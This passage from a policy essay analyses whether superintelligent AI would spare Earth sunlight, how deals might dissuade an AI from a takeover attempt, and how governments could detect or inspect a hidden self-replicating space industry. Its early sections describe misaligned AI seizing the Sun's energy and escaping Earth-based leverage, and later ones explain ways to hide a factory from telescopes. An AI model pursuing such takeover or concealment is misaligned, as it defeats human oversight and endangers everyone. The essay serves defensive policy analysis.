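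*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* starts from the fact that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. It compares asking an AI to leave a gap in its Dyson swarm for Earth to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, about the same fraction of the $170 billion he had. Arnault could easily afford it, but whether he would give it to you depends on whether he wants to.

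The gap would let out more sunlight than Yudkowsky suggests, because the Sun is much wider than Earth and its light reaches us from the whole disc. If the swarm were a single layer at Mercury's distance, an opening wide enough to keep the entire Sun visible from Earth would let out about 1/73,000 of the Sun's light. In the analogy, that raises the request to $2.3 million. However, a second layer of collectors could catch most of the light that missed Earth.

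Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight wouldn't be enough to protect Earth. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would radiate nearly all the energy it caught as waste heat, so Earth would receive about as much energy from the swarm as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat gives about 70°C of warming, which would make Earth uninhabitable. To prevent this, the AI would have to direct the heat away from Earth, block it, or build a much smaller swarm.

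Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the AI wanting nearly all the sunlight. He gives two main reasons to expect this. First, companies want AI that keeps working on hard problems, so they will replace any system that is content with a little energy and does nothing useful. Second, an AI with many goals probably has at least one that it could always advance further with more energy. Even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work.

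These reasons make unlimited expansion plausible, but they don't prove that every AI would pursue it. An AI could work tirelessly on the tasks people gave it without wanting the Sun's energy. But Yudkowsky is right on the narrower point that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect people from an AI that wants all of it and doesn't care about them.

### If it cared a little

Readers commenting on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another copy of the essay, object that an AI might care about people slightly. If sparing Earth means giving up one part in 73,000 of the AI's energy, even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough for the AI to do it. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for helping people might well end up with such a preference.

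Yudkowsky agrees that an AI with some fondness for life on Earth would behave differently. In that case, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because keeping eight billion human bodies alive takes about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight Earth receives. But he thinks nobody knows how to reliably give an AI that fondness.

Slight concern might also fail to protect people for other reasons. The AI might care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as keeping a small population as a curiosity. Besides losing sunlight, an AI that spared Earth would risk people attacking it or building a rival, and early on, nearly all the factories it could use would be on Earth. An AI that cared only slightly might consider people too dangerous to leave alone, even if it were willing to give up the sunlight.

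An AI that felt secure would lose little by waiting. The Sun has about five billion years left, so delaying a swarm by two years would lose roughly the same fraction of the Sun's remaining light as the fraction that reaches Earth. An AI that cares only slightly about humans is therefore most dangerous while it still has rivals, because once it is far ahead, it can be generous and lose little.

### Trade and deals

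People might also trade with the AI for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dog buns for hot dogs saves the more productive country one hour of work out of 26 and the less productive country five hours out of 50.

He replies that this rule shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than taking the other side's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but for many owners that work was worth less than the horses' feed. Similarly, the AI would gain from leaving Earth its sunlight only if people used it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same light. A superintelligent AI with its own factories would probably find very few such things.

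Trade is more promising before the AI has those factories, because it still needs chips and rockets from Earth and can't easily replace them. People would lose this bargaining power as the AI's industry came closer to making everything it needs, so an agreement would have to include some way of binding the AI later.

People could try to use that early period to make deals with AI systems. They might, for example, offer an AI a share of space resources if it cooperated and revealed any attempt by other AI systems to seize power. Forethought's list of likely research topics for 2026 included the question of when such deals could reduce the risk of a takeover.

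A simple model illustrates why an AI might accept a guaranteed share of resources instead of attempting a takeover. Suppose a takeover attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, and the AI gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*. With a 10% chance of success, it would want more than 10%. If it values resources by their square root, so that each additional unit is worth less to it, the required share falls to *p*², or 1% in this example.

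Either offer could be met with a small share of the resources in space, since 1% of the Sun's energy is about 200 billion times what humanity uses. The difficulty is that the AI would have to trust future governments to honour the deal, and people would have to trust the AI to honour it even after it had become too strong to punish. An AI that was almost certain it could succeed without a deal, or that valued the last few per cent of the Sun's energy as much as the first few, would have little reason to accept.

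### No home to threaten

A human leader who seized power through space would usually have people and property on Earth that governments could threaten, but a misaligned AI might care about neither. While the AI depended on Earth, people could threaten its data centres and chip factories. Once its industry in space could run without Earth, they could threaten only its machines in space.

Human leaders could try to escape retaliation by leaving Earth, but they would need air, food and heavy shielding against radiation. An AI would need power and cooling, and its chips tolerate far more radiation than people do. In tests, Google's chips took 15,000 rad without permanent failure, although their memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad. A single dose of about 500 rad kills most people without treatment.

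Bargaining might also break down more completely. Even hostile governments usually want to survive and keep some of what they have, so their rivals have something to offer them. An AI might want something that people couldn't accept, or see no benefit in an agreement it expected to outgrow.

The AI would have some disadvantages too. It would start without citizens, legal authority or an army, and its developers could shut it down on Earth if they discovered what it was doing early enough. Rival countries would also have a better reason to cooperate against it than against one another, since none could expect to share in its victory. The greatest danger might come from a government or company that thought it controlled the AI and kept supplying it with chips until it no longer needed them.

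## Finding a hidden industrial build-up in deep space

On 2 January 2025, the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official catalogue of asteroids, mistakenly announced Elon Musk's Tesla Roadster as a new asteroid, 2018 CN41. The car was still attached to the rocket stage that had sent it around the Sun in 2018, and its orbit came within 240,000 kilometres of Earth, closer than the Moon. The Center deleted the entry less than 17 hours later.

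Governments can cut off a space industry's chips or block its supply rockets only if they know the industry exists. They could easily miss one, as they might have missed the Tesla Roadster that was mistaken for an asteroid. Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (2025) reports that an amateur in Turkey found the object by running his own software on old survey data. The Minor Planet Center's checks failed to match it to any known spacecraft, partly because it orbits the Sun and most satellites orbit Earth. Yet the Center had correctly labelled it as artificial in 2018, and a public NASA database listed its orbit. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell recognised it after the discoverer asked about it on a mailing list.

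Such mistakes are common. In 2007 the Center catalogued the European probe Rosetta as an asteroid, and between 2020 and 2022 it did the same with at least four other spacecraft and rocket stages. After the Rosetta mistake it called the available information on distant spacecraft "deplorable" and asked for a single public list. That list still didn't exist at the time of the Roadster mistake.

A rocket stage that hit the far side of the Moon in March 2022 was harder to identify. Astronomers first spotted it in 2015 and thought it came from a SpaceX launch. Three weeks before the impact, a NASA researcher noticed that that SpaceX mission had not gone near the Moon. The object's path, traced backwards, matched a Chinese lunar mission of 2014, and its colour fitted a Chinese rocket better than a SpaceX one. The astronomer Bill Gray writes in Project Pluto's *Upper stage impacting the moon on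 2026 August 5* (2026) that, as far as he knows, China has never acknowledged it. The impact left two craters, although an empty rocket stage should leave only one. According to the South China Morning Post's *US team says Chinese rocket booster hit moon*, an American team suspects an "undisclosed, additional payload". Astronomers had observed the rocket stage occasionally for seven years without finding out what it was carrying.

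Tracking can work well when people know what to look for. Gray's software predicted in September 2025 that a Falcon 9 stage would hit the Moon on 5 August 2026, and it did. CNN's *A SpaceX rocket collided with the moon. Here’s what to know* (2026) reports that a telescope in Chile detected gas from the impact. Gray had relied on asteroid surveys and amateurs because the American military does not track such objects.

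### Who watches what

Launches are the hardest part of a space project to hide. Infrared satellites built to warn of missile attacks can spot a rocket's exhaust from thousands of kilometres away. The United States, Russia and China all have such satellites. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Space Force ordered ten more in June 2025 for $1.2 billion, due by fiscal year 2029. These satellites can detect a launch and roughly where the rocket is heading, but not what is inside it.

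In low orbit, the Space Force tracks objects mainly by radar, which can follow something as small as an astronaut's lost glove. Radar works badly at long range because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. The Moon is about 400 times further away than a satellite in low orbit, so an echo from the same object at that distance would be 400⁴, or about 26 billion, times fainter. Sunlight reflected by the object spreads out only on the way back, so it would be 160,000 times fainter. Beyond Earth orbit, tracking therefore depends mostly on telescopes.

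The Space Force has only begun to monitor the region around the Moon. Albon (2026) reports in *AFRL Plans to Award $30M for Cislunar Operations Project* that the region's volume is 1,728 times that of the space inside geosynchronous orbit, where many communications satellites sit. Since 1,728 is 12³, the region must extend about 12 times as far from Earth, or about 500,000 kilometres. Major General Stephen Purdy said in October 2026 that "we really don't see what's going on in that arena". The new programme Albon describes has $30 million for 15 small contracts in communications, navigation and tracking.

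America's first satellite for tracking objects near the Moon, Oracle-M, has been delayed repeatedly. Its developer, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), once expected delivery in mid-2024. Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27* (2026) reports that it will now launch in mid-2027, after a change of rocket. Oracle-M will track known objects. A second satellite, Oracle-P, which AFRL hoped to launch in 2027, would search for unknown or lost ones, which matters more for finding someone who is trying to hide. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, says that the Space Force wants working systems for the region by the end of fiscal year 2029.

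Further out, nearly all monitoring comes from asteroid surveys. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, should photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years. NASA has committed to launching NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope designed to detect asteroids' heat, by June 2028. Both have a lot of space to search, since a sphere around the Sun that reaches as far as Earth has about 26 million times the volume of the region Purdy worries about. By 2025, surveys had found a little under half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide.

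The surveys also try to discard the observations that a warning system would need. Observing rocket stages takes time away from finding dangerous asteroids, so the Minor Planet Center is working with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on a way to filter distant spacecraft out of its data.

### Stone's case for concealment

Stone thinks the builder of a Dyson swarm might pass as an asteroid miner for years. The swarm's collectors could be about a millimetre thick and nearly invisible when turned edge-on to Earth. The builder could also work on the far side of the Sun, where glare would hide the activity. The builder could keep the collectors near the asteroid and, if anyone noticed them, say they were only powering the mine. Stone puts the chance that someone could do this at about 20% and doubts that the secret would last long, but thinks even a short period might be enough to create a decisive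 lead.

The thin collectors are the weakest part of his case. A sheet that catches one gigawatt of sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun covers about 0.73 square kilometres. Tilted one degree from edge-on, it presents as much area to Earth as an asteroid 130 metres wide. A collector also has to face the Sun at least roughly, and one further from the Sun than Earth is can't face it squarely while staying edge-on to Earth. In the middle of the asteroid belt, a collector turned edge-on to Earth would catch at most 37% of the available sunlight, and usually much less. The best place to hide a collector this way is closer to Earth. On Earth's own orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the planet, an edge-on collector would still catch 87%.

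Sunlight also pushes thin sheets further off course than it pushes rocks. A free-floating collector weighing one kilogram per square metre would drift about 15,000 kilometres in a month from the path of a rock that started beside it. Anyone who measured its orbit carefully would realise it was hollow or very thin. The builder could avoid this by anchoring its collectors to an asteroid.

The far side of the Sun is a much better hiding place. NEO Surveyor is designed to look no closer than 45 degrees to the Sun, so it can't see the half of Earth's orbit on the far side. An asteroid on a nearly circular orbit 1% larger than Earth's would take about 34 years to drift across that hidden half. Telescopes on the ground can look somewhat closer to the Sun at twilight, but only for a short time each day and through more of the atmosphere.

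Some telescopes that study the Sun also image the sky within a few degrees of it and have revealed thousands of comets there, but they are much less sensitive than asteroid surveys. If an industrial plant directly behind the Sun reflected as little light as a dark asteroid, it would have to catch roughly 60 terawatts of sunlight, about three times humanity's energy use, before these telescopes could detect it.

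Mining is a believable cover story because miners have ordinary reasons for secrecy. AstroForge initially planned to keep its target asteroid secret so that competitors couldn't get there first. McDowell publicly criticised the company on 14 January 2025, and 15 days later it named the asteroid, citing pushback from scientists as one reason. Public criticism would presumably be less effective against a company trying to hide a swarm.

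### Waste heat

Nearly all the sunlight that a factory absorbs eventually leaves as heat, however thin its collectors are. An asteroid does the same. If it has diameter *D* and absorbs all the sunlight that hits it, it gives off

*P* = π(*D*/2)² × *S*,

where *S* is the strength of sunlight, 1,361 watts per square metre at Earth's distance from the Sun. A 140-metre asteroid therefore gives off about 21 megawatts. A plant that took in one gigawatt would give off as much heat as an asteroid 970 metres wide. If it needed one gigawatt of electricity and its solar panels were 20% efficient, it would absorb five gigawatts and match an asteroid 2.2 kilometres wide.

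Astronomers have found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids that large, so a new one would attract attention. The one-gigawatt plant gives off 48 times as much heat as the 140-metre asteroid. Infrared brightness falls with the square of distance, so if both were equally warm, a telescope could detect the plant from nearly seven times as far away.

A builder could hide a plant's heat by placing the plant beside an object that is already warm. Eros, the large asteroid from Stone's mining scenario, absorbs about 140 gigawatts of sunlight on average, so a one-gigawatt plant next to it would add less than 1% to the heat it gives off. Eros's brightness varies by much more than that as it spins, because it is elongated. But after seven doublings in output, the plant would give off nearly as much heat as Eros, and astronomers would probably have noticed well before then.

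The builder could also direct its heat away from Earth. The James Webb Space Telescope has a thin five-layer shield that keeps its instruments below −220°C while the sunny side is hot enough to burn skin. A similar shield on the Earth-facing side of a factory's radiators could hide most of their heat from Earth. The radiators would then emit heat from only one side, so they would need twice the area, which is feasible. But the heat would still travel towards other parts of the solar system, where another telescope could detect it. Hiding from several widely separated telescopes would be much harder, especially if the builder didn't know where they all were.

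None of this helps much in finding the seed. NASA's design for a lunar seed factory used 1.7 megawatts, and an asteroid only 40 metres wide gives off as much heat. Surveys have found only a small share of asteroids that size. The seed would be easier to find on the Moon, because orbiters photograph the surface in detail. One of them found the two craters from the 2022 impact, the larger of which was 18 metres across, and NASA's factory would be 120 metres across.

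### How much warning others would have

The warning time depends on how much the industry still has to grow after others notice it, and how fast. If they notice it at power *P*₁ and have to act before it reaches *P*₂, the time available is

*W* = *T* × log₂(*P*₂/*P*₁) − *D*,

where *T* is the doubling time and *D* is how long they take to identify the industry and agree on a response. The table gives the number of doublings left before the industry reaches two possible values of *P*₂.

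| Power when noticed | Asteroid that gives off as much heat | Doublings left before it passes human energy use | Doublings left before it reaches 0.1% of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 megawatts (NASA's seed) | 40 metres wide | 23 | 58 |
| 1 gigawatt | 970 metres | 14 | 48 |
| 1 terawatt | 31 kilometres | 4 | 38 |
| 1,000 terawatts | 970 kilometres | already passed | 28 |

Growing from one gigawatt to a thousandth of the Sun's output takes 48 doublings. This would take less than a year at one doubling a week, four years at one a month, and almost a century at one every two years.

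The last row shows that nobody could keep a swarm secret until it was finished. At 1,000 terawatts, it would give off as much heat as an asteroid larger than Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Stone is right that concealment wouldn't last long, at least when measured in doublings.

But rivals might lose their chance to respond long before the industry reached 0.1% of the Sun's output. An industry that used more energy than everyone on Earth could build weapons or deflect attacks on a scale that nobody else could match. Starting from one gigawatt, it would pass human energy use after 14 doublings. If other governments took a year to identify it and agree what to do, they would have about two months left if it doubled every month, and 27 years if it doubled every two years. If it doubled every week, it would pass human energy use in 14 weeks, before they had agreed what to do.

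A plant behind the Sun could leave them with even less. If nobody noticed it until it reached 60 terawatts, it would already have passed human energy use. This is the strongest version of Stone's argument, and it makes his 20% look reasonable for a builder whose machines double every month or faster. That figure looks too high for the slower industry that engineers have designed, because the builder would have to keep the secret for decades.

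Deliveries from Earth could reveal the builder earlier. With the same ratio of machinery to power as NASA's design, a one-gigawatt factory would contain about 59,000 tonnes of machinery. At 95% closure, 2,900 tonnes would come from Earth, which is about 20 full Starship loads, not counting refuelling flights. Even 99% closure would require four loads. Repeated shipments to one unremarkable asteroid would be hard to explain, so a secret factory would need almost complete closure from the start.

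Developing the machines would also be hard to hide. Critics of Stone's argument say development might take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, with thousands of engineers, test flights and suppliers. Very capable AI could shrink the workforce and run many of the tests in simulation, but somebody would still have to test the machines on real rock.

### Working out what it is for

Finding a factory is easier than showing that its owner intends to dominate anyone. A mine that builds solar collectors to power more mining is physically identical to the first stage of a swarm, and its owner might not have decided yet whether to build the full swarm.

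Growth would be the best clue, because a mine that supplies customers on Earth has no obvious reason to keep doubling its power when it isn't shipping much more metal. Infrared telescopes could measure the growth from the plant's heat, without the owner's cooperation. If the plant doubled every month, its heat would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. No natural object does that, so the growth would be easy to recognise, but there would be little time to respond. If the plant doubled every two years, its heat would rise only 41% in a year, which astronomers could easily mistake for the effect of an asteroid's changing distance or orientation. Growth that slow could go unrecognised for several years, though it wouldn't do much harm in that time.

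Governments could ask to visit a suspected site. The Outer Space Treaty requires stations and equipment on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other member countries, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. Nobody has used this rule to inspect an industrial site in space, and a company could argue that the rule doesn't cover collectors floating beside an asteroid, since they are not on a celestial body. An inspection craft might also need a year to get there, and a factory that doubled in size every month would be about 4,000 times larger by then.

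False alarms are dangerous too. A government that misread a peaceful mine as a bid for domination might attack the mine or the country that owned it.

### Sensors and rules that would add time

More sensitive telescopes near Earth would increase warning time only modestly. A telescope ten times as sensitive could find a factory at a tenth of the power, which is only 3.3 doublings earlier. If the factory's power doubles every month, that adds a little over three months of warning.

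A telescope that orbited near Venus and looked outwards could give far more warning, because it would regularly see the parts of Earth's orbit that the Sun hides from us. Finding a plant there at one gigawatt instead of 60 terawatts would mean finding it 16 doublings earlier, or 16 months earlier if it doubled every month. The telescope would also detect much of the heat that a factory directed away from Earth. The B612 Foundation, a private group concerned about asteroid impacts, proposed a telescope of this kind in 2012 but failed to raise the money. Two or three of them spread around the Sun would cover most of the places where a plant could be hidden.

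A cheaper improvement would be to keep the observations that asteroid astronomers want to discard. The Minor Planet Center could pass its observations of every suspected spacecraft to a second organisation, which would track the object and try to identify its owner. Much of this work now depends on a few people like Gray and McDowell.

Better reporting would make the search easier by reducing the number of unexplained objects. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires countries to tell the United Nations about objects they launch into Earth orbit or beyond, including their general function. But it sets no firm deadline, and the orbital details it asks for describe paths around Earth. McDowell notes that nobody has to file a public flight plan for deep space. In September 2024 the American Astronomical Society called on American operators to publish their spacecraft's trajectories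 and keep them up to date. If everyone did this, an object that matched no published trajectory and didn't move like a rock would look suspicious.

A rule could require factory owners to report their total power and mass each time either one doubled, since annual reports would be nearly useless for an industry that doubled every month. Owners could lie, but observers could check the power figure with infrared telescopes, and a false report would be clearer evidence of bad intentions than a large mine would be.

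A global agreement looks unlikely soon. SIPRI's *Space security governance* reports that United Nations talks on space security stalled in 2025, when the United States and Israel opposed basic resolutions, including the annual one on preventing an arms race in space. It says there is more room for discussion between China and European countries.

The United States could do a lot without a treaty, because American companies launch most of the world's payload and need government licences for their launches. It could require every company seeking a deep-space licence to publish the mission's trajectory, alongside any checks on the cargo before launch. But other countries would still have to trust the American government to report its own secret missions, or build telescopes that could find them.

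## Inspecting payloads and controlling supplies before launch

Inspectors on the ground can open a container, X-ray a machine and question the engineers who built it. Once the machine is in space, everyone else has to guess its purpose from its orbit and the heat it gives off. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate that would examine every payload for weapons before launch. A similar body could look for equipment that could start a self-replicating industry.

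### The Soviet plan

In *Establishment of an international system of verification of the non-deployment of weapons* (1988), the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Before each launch, member countries would tell the inspectorate the planned time, rocket and orbit, and describe the payload in general terms. Permanent teams with diplomatic immunity would live near every launch site and examine each payload before technicians mounted it on the rocket. They could also visit agreed factories, laboratories and warehouses. Members would share the cost and elect an inspector-general for five years.

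A country that suspected a secret launch could demand an explanation through the inspectorate. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the country could request a special inspection of the launch site and of the places where rocket stages and spacecraft came down. If the inspectorate agreed, the suspected country would have to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in without delay.

The plan left blank the size of the inspection teams and most of the deadlines. The host country had to agree to the head of each team and approve any instruments the team brought. The inspectors had a right of access, but the plan contained no procedure for stopping a launch if they found a weapon. It also defined a weapon as something built or converted to strike a target, so a lunar factory would have passed inspection.

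### Why the United States refused

The two countries had swapped sides since the 1960s. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, recounts that President Eisenhower insisted on inspection when he proposed in 1960 to ban nuclear weapons in space. Two years later, American defence officials feared that foreign inspectors would expose their new spy satellites, which belonged to an agency kept secret until 1992. President Kennedy dropped the demand, and Soviet diplomats, who had been just as wary of inspection, soon agreed to a ban without it.

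When the Soviet delegate first suggested an inspectorate in 1987, American officials doubted that he was serious. *Soviets Propose International Panel for On-Site Inspections of All Space Launches* (Los Angeles Times) quotes the American delegate, Thomas Barthelemy, who wanted the Soviets to start by being more open about their own launches. He also complained that the idea did little about missiles, and the detailed plan of 1988 exempted ballistic missiles that put nothing into orbit. *Confidence Building Measures Using Space Resources* (Doyle, 1998) reports that the United States then argued that existing treaties made an inspectorate unnecessary. Doyle, a specialist in space law, calls this untenable because those treaties didn't bind every country or cover every weapon.

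Secrecy and cheating came up repeatedly in the wider talks. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Prevention of an Arms Race* (1990), an unnamed delegation rejects a ban on anti-satellite weapons because of problems with verification, definitions, disclosure of information and "break-out potential", the ability to prepare legally and then deploy weapons quickly. *Monitoring Space Weaponry* (Garrity, Gore and colleagues, 1988), a study from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, lists payload inspection among the measures that a ban on space weapons might need. It warns that a weapon already in orbit might give almost no sign of what it was.

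Cost was a bigger obstacle for other schemes. Doyle thinks it was probably why a 1978 French proposal for an international agency with its own monitoring satellites failed. Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, describe a 2004 Chinese and Russian paper that lists reluctance to pay among the standard objections to verification.

The most important reason was probably missile defence. The Reagan administration hoped to put interceptors in orbit, and competent inspectors would have found them. Gleason (2024), of the Aerospace Corporation's policy centre, concludes that the administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons mainly to protect this programme, while publicly blaming the difficulty of verification. Golden Dome creates the same conflict today, since a government that plans to launch thousands of interceptors has little reason to invite foreign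 inspectors to its launch pads.

### Launch sites and licences

Rockets reach orbit from a few dozen sites in about a dozen countries. In his note for Forethought, Moorhouse points out that these sites are very hard to conceal and easy to sabotage. Governments already control them. China's main launch company is state-owned, and American companies need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

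The FAA's authority over payloads would cover a seed. Federal law lets the agency block a payload that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy, unless another agency regulates it. In 2016 the FAA used this process to approve a lunar lander from the company Moon Express, which never flew it. But no rule requires reviewers to look for machines that could copy themselves, and the FAA doesn't review the government's own payloads.

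Companies can also get around a refusal at home by launching from another country. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission. It paid a $900,000 fine only after the satellites were in orbit.

Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002 with more than 140 members, members are supposed to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. The notices include the type of rocket and the time, place and direction of the launch, but not the payload. China has never joined. Gallagher and Steinbruner found that the United States was the only major spacefaring member that sent no notices, though in 2010 it promised to announce most of its launches.

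Detecting unannounced launches would depend heavily on the United States, which, according to the Secure World Foundation (2024), operates the only launch detection system that covers the whole globe.

Foreign officials have been stationed at launch sites before. When Chinese rockets carried American satellites in the 1990s, the United States required Defense Department monitors at the site, according to the House Select Committee's *Launch Site Security in the PRC* (1999). The monitors were there to protect American technology from the hosts. They had reason to worry, because one Chinese visitor got a site badge by showing a business card that gave his job as "intelligence officer". With an inspectorate, the hosts would have to worry about the inspectors, since any government could nominate spies.

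### Rockets, fuel and parts

A country without rockets would struggle to buy them. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, 35 countries have agreed to strictly limit exports of large rockets and never to export the factories that make them. This keeps newcomers out, but it doesn't affect the United States, Russia or China, which build their own.

Fuel is hard to ration because methane and oxygen are widely available. Each Starship flight burns roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, of which about 1,100 tonnes is methane and the rest is liquid oxygen. The world ships more than 400 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year, enough for over 350,000 flights, and plants can make the oxygen from air anywhere with enough electricity. Inspectors can still find the tanks and plants in satellite photographs and use deliveries to estimate how often a site can launch.

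Advanced chips look like a better chokepoint, but a lunar factory might need few of them at first. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from ASML. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including some foreign products made with American technology, though it has relaxed some of the rules. But an excavator's motors can run on simple chips that many countries make, including China, and people or AI on Earth could do the difficult thinking and send instructions by radio.

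The most precise bearings and the processors that best resist radiation also come from a small number of firms, and export controls already cover many of these products. These controls could seriously delay a small country, but they would not stop an American company launching from Florida, because American export rules explicitly exclude launches into space from the definition of an export.

### How much a seed would stand out

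Inspectors who only weighed payloads would probably miss a small seed. Payload totalled 2,000 tonnes in 2024, and the total for 2026 is about 3,400 tonnes if it has grown by 30% a year, which is Moorhouse's very rough figure for the growth in launches.

The equipment also needs fuel to get from low orbit to the Moon's surface, which takes a change in speed of about 6 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 3.7 kilometres a second, the mass in low orbit has to be

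e^(6/3.7) ≈ 5

times the mass that lands. If half of what lands is the lander itself, each tonne of factory equipment takes about ten tonnes in low orbit.

| | Equipment on the Moon | Mass needed in low orbit | Compared with all payload in 2026 | Starship flights at 150 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues' first shipment | 7.7 tonnes | 77 tonnes | 2% | 1 |
| Everything they would send over about 12 years, with fast printers | 41 tonnes | 410 tonnes | 12% | 3 |
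| NASA's seed | 100 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 29% | 7 |

Annual launch mass normally grows each year by about ten times the mass of the smallest seed, so that seed would not stand out. NASA's seed would be conspicuous, but so would the cargo for an ordinary Moon base. Inspectors who only track mass could tell that somebody is sending heavy equipment to the Moon, but not that the equipment can multiply.

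Inspectors would therefore have to recognise a seed, but it consists of excavators, furnaces, printers and robots, all of which a Moon base could also use. Negotiators had a similar problem in 1978 and 1979. According to Gleason, the Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon because it could manoeuvre, had a robotic arm and could bring objects back to Earth.

A better test would look at all the equipment together. Inspectors could list every part in the machines, then work out how many of those parts the machines could make from lunar soil. A base that can print only its own brackets and paving slabs would have low closure. A set of machines that could make 90% of its own mass would need a much closer look. Inspectors would have to keep a running list for each destination, because an owner could send the excavators and printers months apart or split them between two companies.

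Software is harder to control. An owner could launch a printer to make spare parts and later radio it designs for another printer. Inspectors would have to judge what the machines might do with much better software than existed at launch. If they were strict, they would have to ban a lot of useful equipment.

### When control from the ground ends

Withholding imported parts stops working if a factory's owner has stored enough of them. Suppose the factory weighs *M*, imports a share *m* of everything it builds and has a stock *S* of imported parts. If deliveries stop, the number of times it can still double is

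log₂(1 + *S*/(*mM*)).

The table shows what a 1,000-tonne factory could do with 100 tonnes of stored parts, ignoring any it used for repairs.

| Closure | Further doublings | Final mass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6 | 3,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 3.5 | 11,000 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 6.7 | 101,000 tonnes |
| 99.99% | 10 | about 1 million tonnes |

At 99.9% closure, the stock lasts for 6.7 doublings. A head start of about that many doublings would give a leader 99% of the total against an otherwise equal rival. The last row could describe a factory that makes everything except bare chips and needs 100 grams of them per tonne of machinery. If governments waited until such a factory looked dangerous, stopping deliveries would make no difference for years.

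They would do better to limit the stockpile from the start. To make a factory stop after one more doubling, they could allow it to store no more than *mM* of imported parts. For a 1,000-tonne factory, that is 50 tonnes at 95% closure but only one tonne at 99.9%. The right limit therefore depends on the factory's true closure, which only someone who can inspect it on the Moon would know.

On the main timetable of Metzger and colleagues, governments would lose most of their influence after about six years and the rest after about 12, as the factory made more of its own parts. If each generation of machines took three months instead of two years, those periods would shrink to about nine and 18 months. Chips that stopped working without regular coded permission from Earth could extend control a little, but only until the factory could make replacements.

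These periods are short compared with the time arms control usually takes. Gleason notes that in May 2013 the United States first raised concerns about Russia's compliance with a treaty on medium-range missiles, that it judged Russia to be violating the treaty in July 2014, and that it withdrew in August 2019. An industry that doubled every year would have grown more than 70-fold between the first complaint and the withdrawal.

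### If the inspecting country is the one expanding

The United States could run the strictest payload inspections in the world and still take the solar system. It launches most of the world's payload, the FAA does not review the US government's own cargo, and export controls could be used to hold back everyone else. In that case the controls would work like the orbital blockade, but through regulation rather than interceptors.

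SpaceX raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Moorhouse says SpaceX inspects everything its rockets carry, mainly to prevent accidents. So it knows a good deal about its customers' payloads, but no customer inspects what it launches for itself.

Gallagher and Steinbruner argue that the United States has to "convey reassurance in order to receive it". They want other countries to help run the monitoring and receive the data, rather than rely on what the United States chooses to share. For payloads, this would mean giving foreign inspectors at American launch sites the power to delay a launch. The Soviet plan would have been too weak for this, since it let the host reject the head of the inspection team.

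Foreign suppliers could provide another check. An American lunar industry that needed advanced chips would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments could refuse to let their companies supply it. Those governments would have to act before the industry had a stockpile. I would not expect them to hold out for long, because they depend on the United States for their defence.

Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest giving the public a say in firms that run critical infrastructure, through board seats and limited government shareholdings. They also want the United States and its allies to keep alternatives to SpaceX. A public director might notice that a company was preparing a seed, but would be little help to other countries if the company's government approved.

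### Current proposals and their cost

Moorhouse suggests international payload inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. He wants them mainly to stop anyone from filling orbit with debris. Inspectors could find the material for this much more easily than a seed, because they would be looking for hundreds or thousands of tonnes of something like sand. He thinks companies and insurers already check payloads carefully for faults, but that hiding a destructive device in one would still be too easy.

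Porteous proposes inspecting satellites in orbit, with agreed rules for approaching them safely and sensors that could detect a nuclear warhead without revealing other secrets. A sealed scanner could similarly check factory equipment before launch by comparing it with a declared design and reporting only whether they matched. This would protect trade secrets, but somebody would still have to examine the design. Inspections in orbit would help if an owner declared a cargo for low orbit and then moved it to a ship bound for the Moon.

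The inspectors would be fairly cheap. Permanently stationing 20 people at each of 30 launch sites, at $250,000 a person, would cost $150 million a year, which is close to what the IAEA spends on its nuclear checks. Delays could cost far more. SpaceX's million data centres would need about 11 launches a day, so if each inspection took a week, about 77 payloads would be waiting at any time.

Inspectors could avoid most of that queue by checking and sealing payloads at the factory, or by checking only a sample. But checking a random 10% of flights would give them only a 10% chance of catching a seed that fitted on one flight. Even if the seed were split across seven flights, each carrying recognisable factory equipment, the chance of catching at least one would be 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). It would be better to inspect all cargo leaving Earth orbit and only sample the rest. Most satellite operators would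 then face few delays, and most of the delays would fall on lunar bases and asteroid miners.

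## A rival attacks before the leader breaks out

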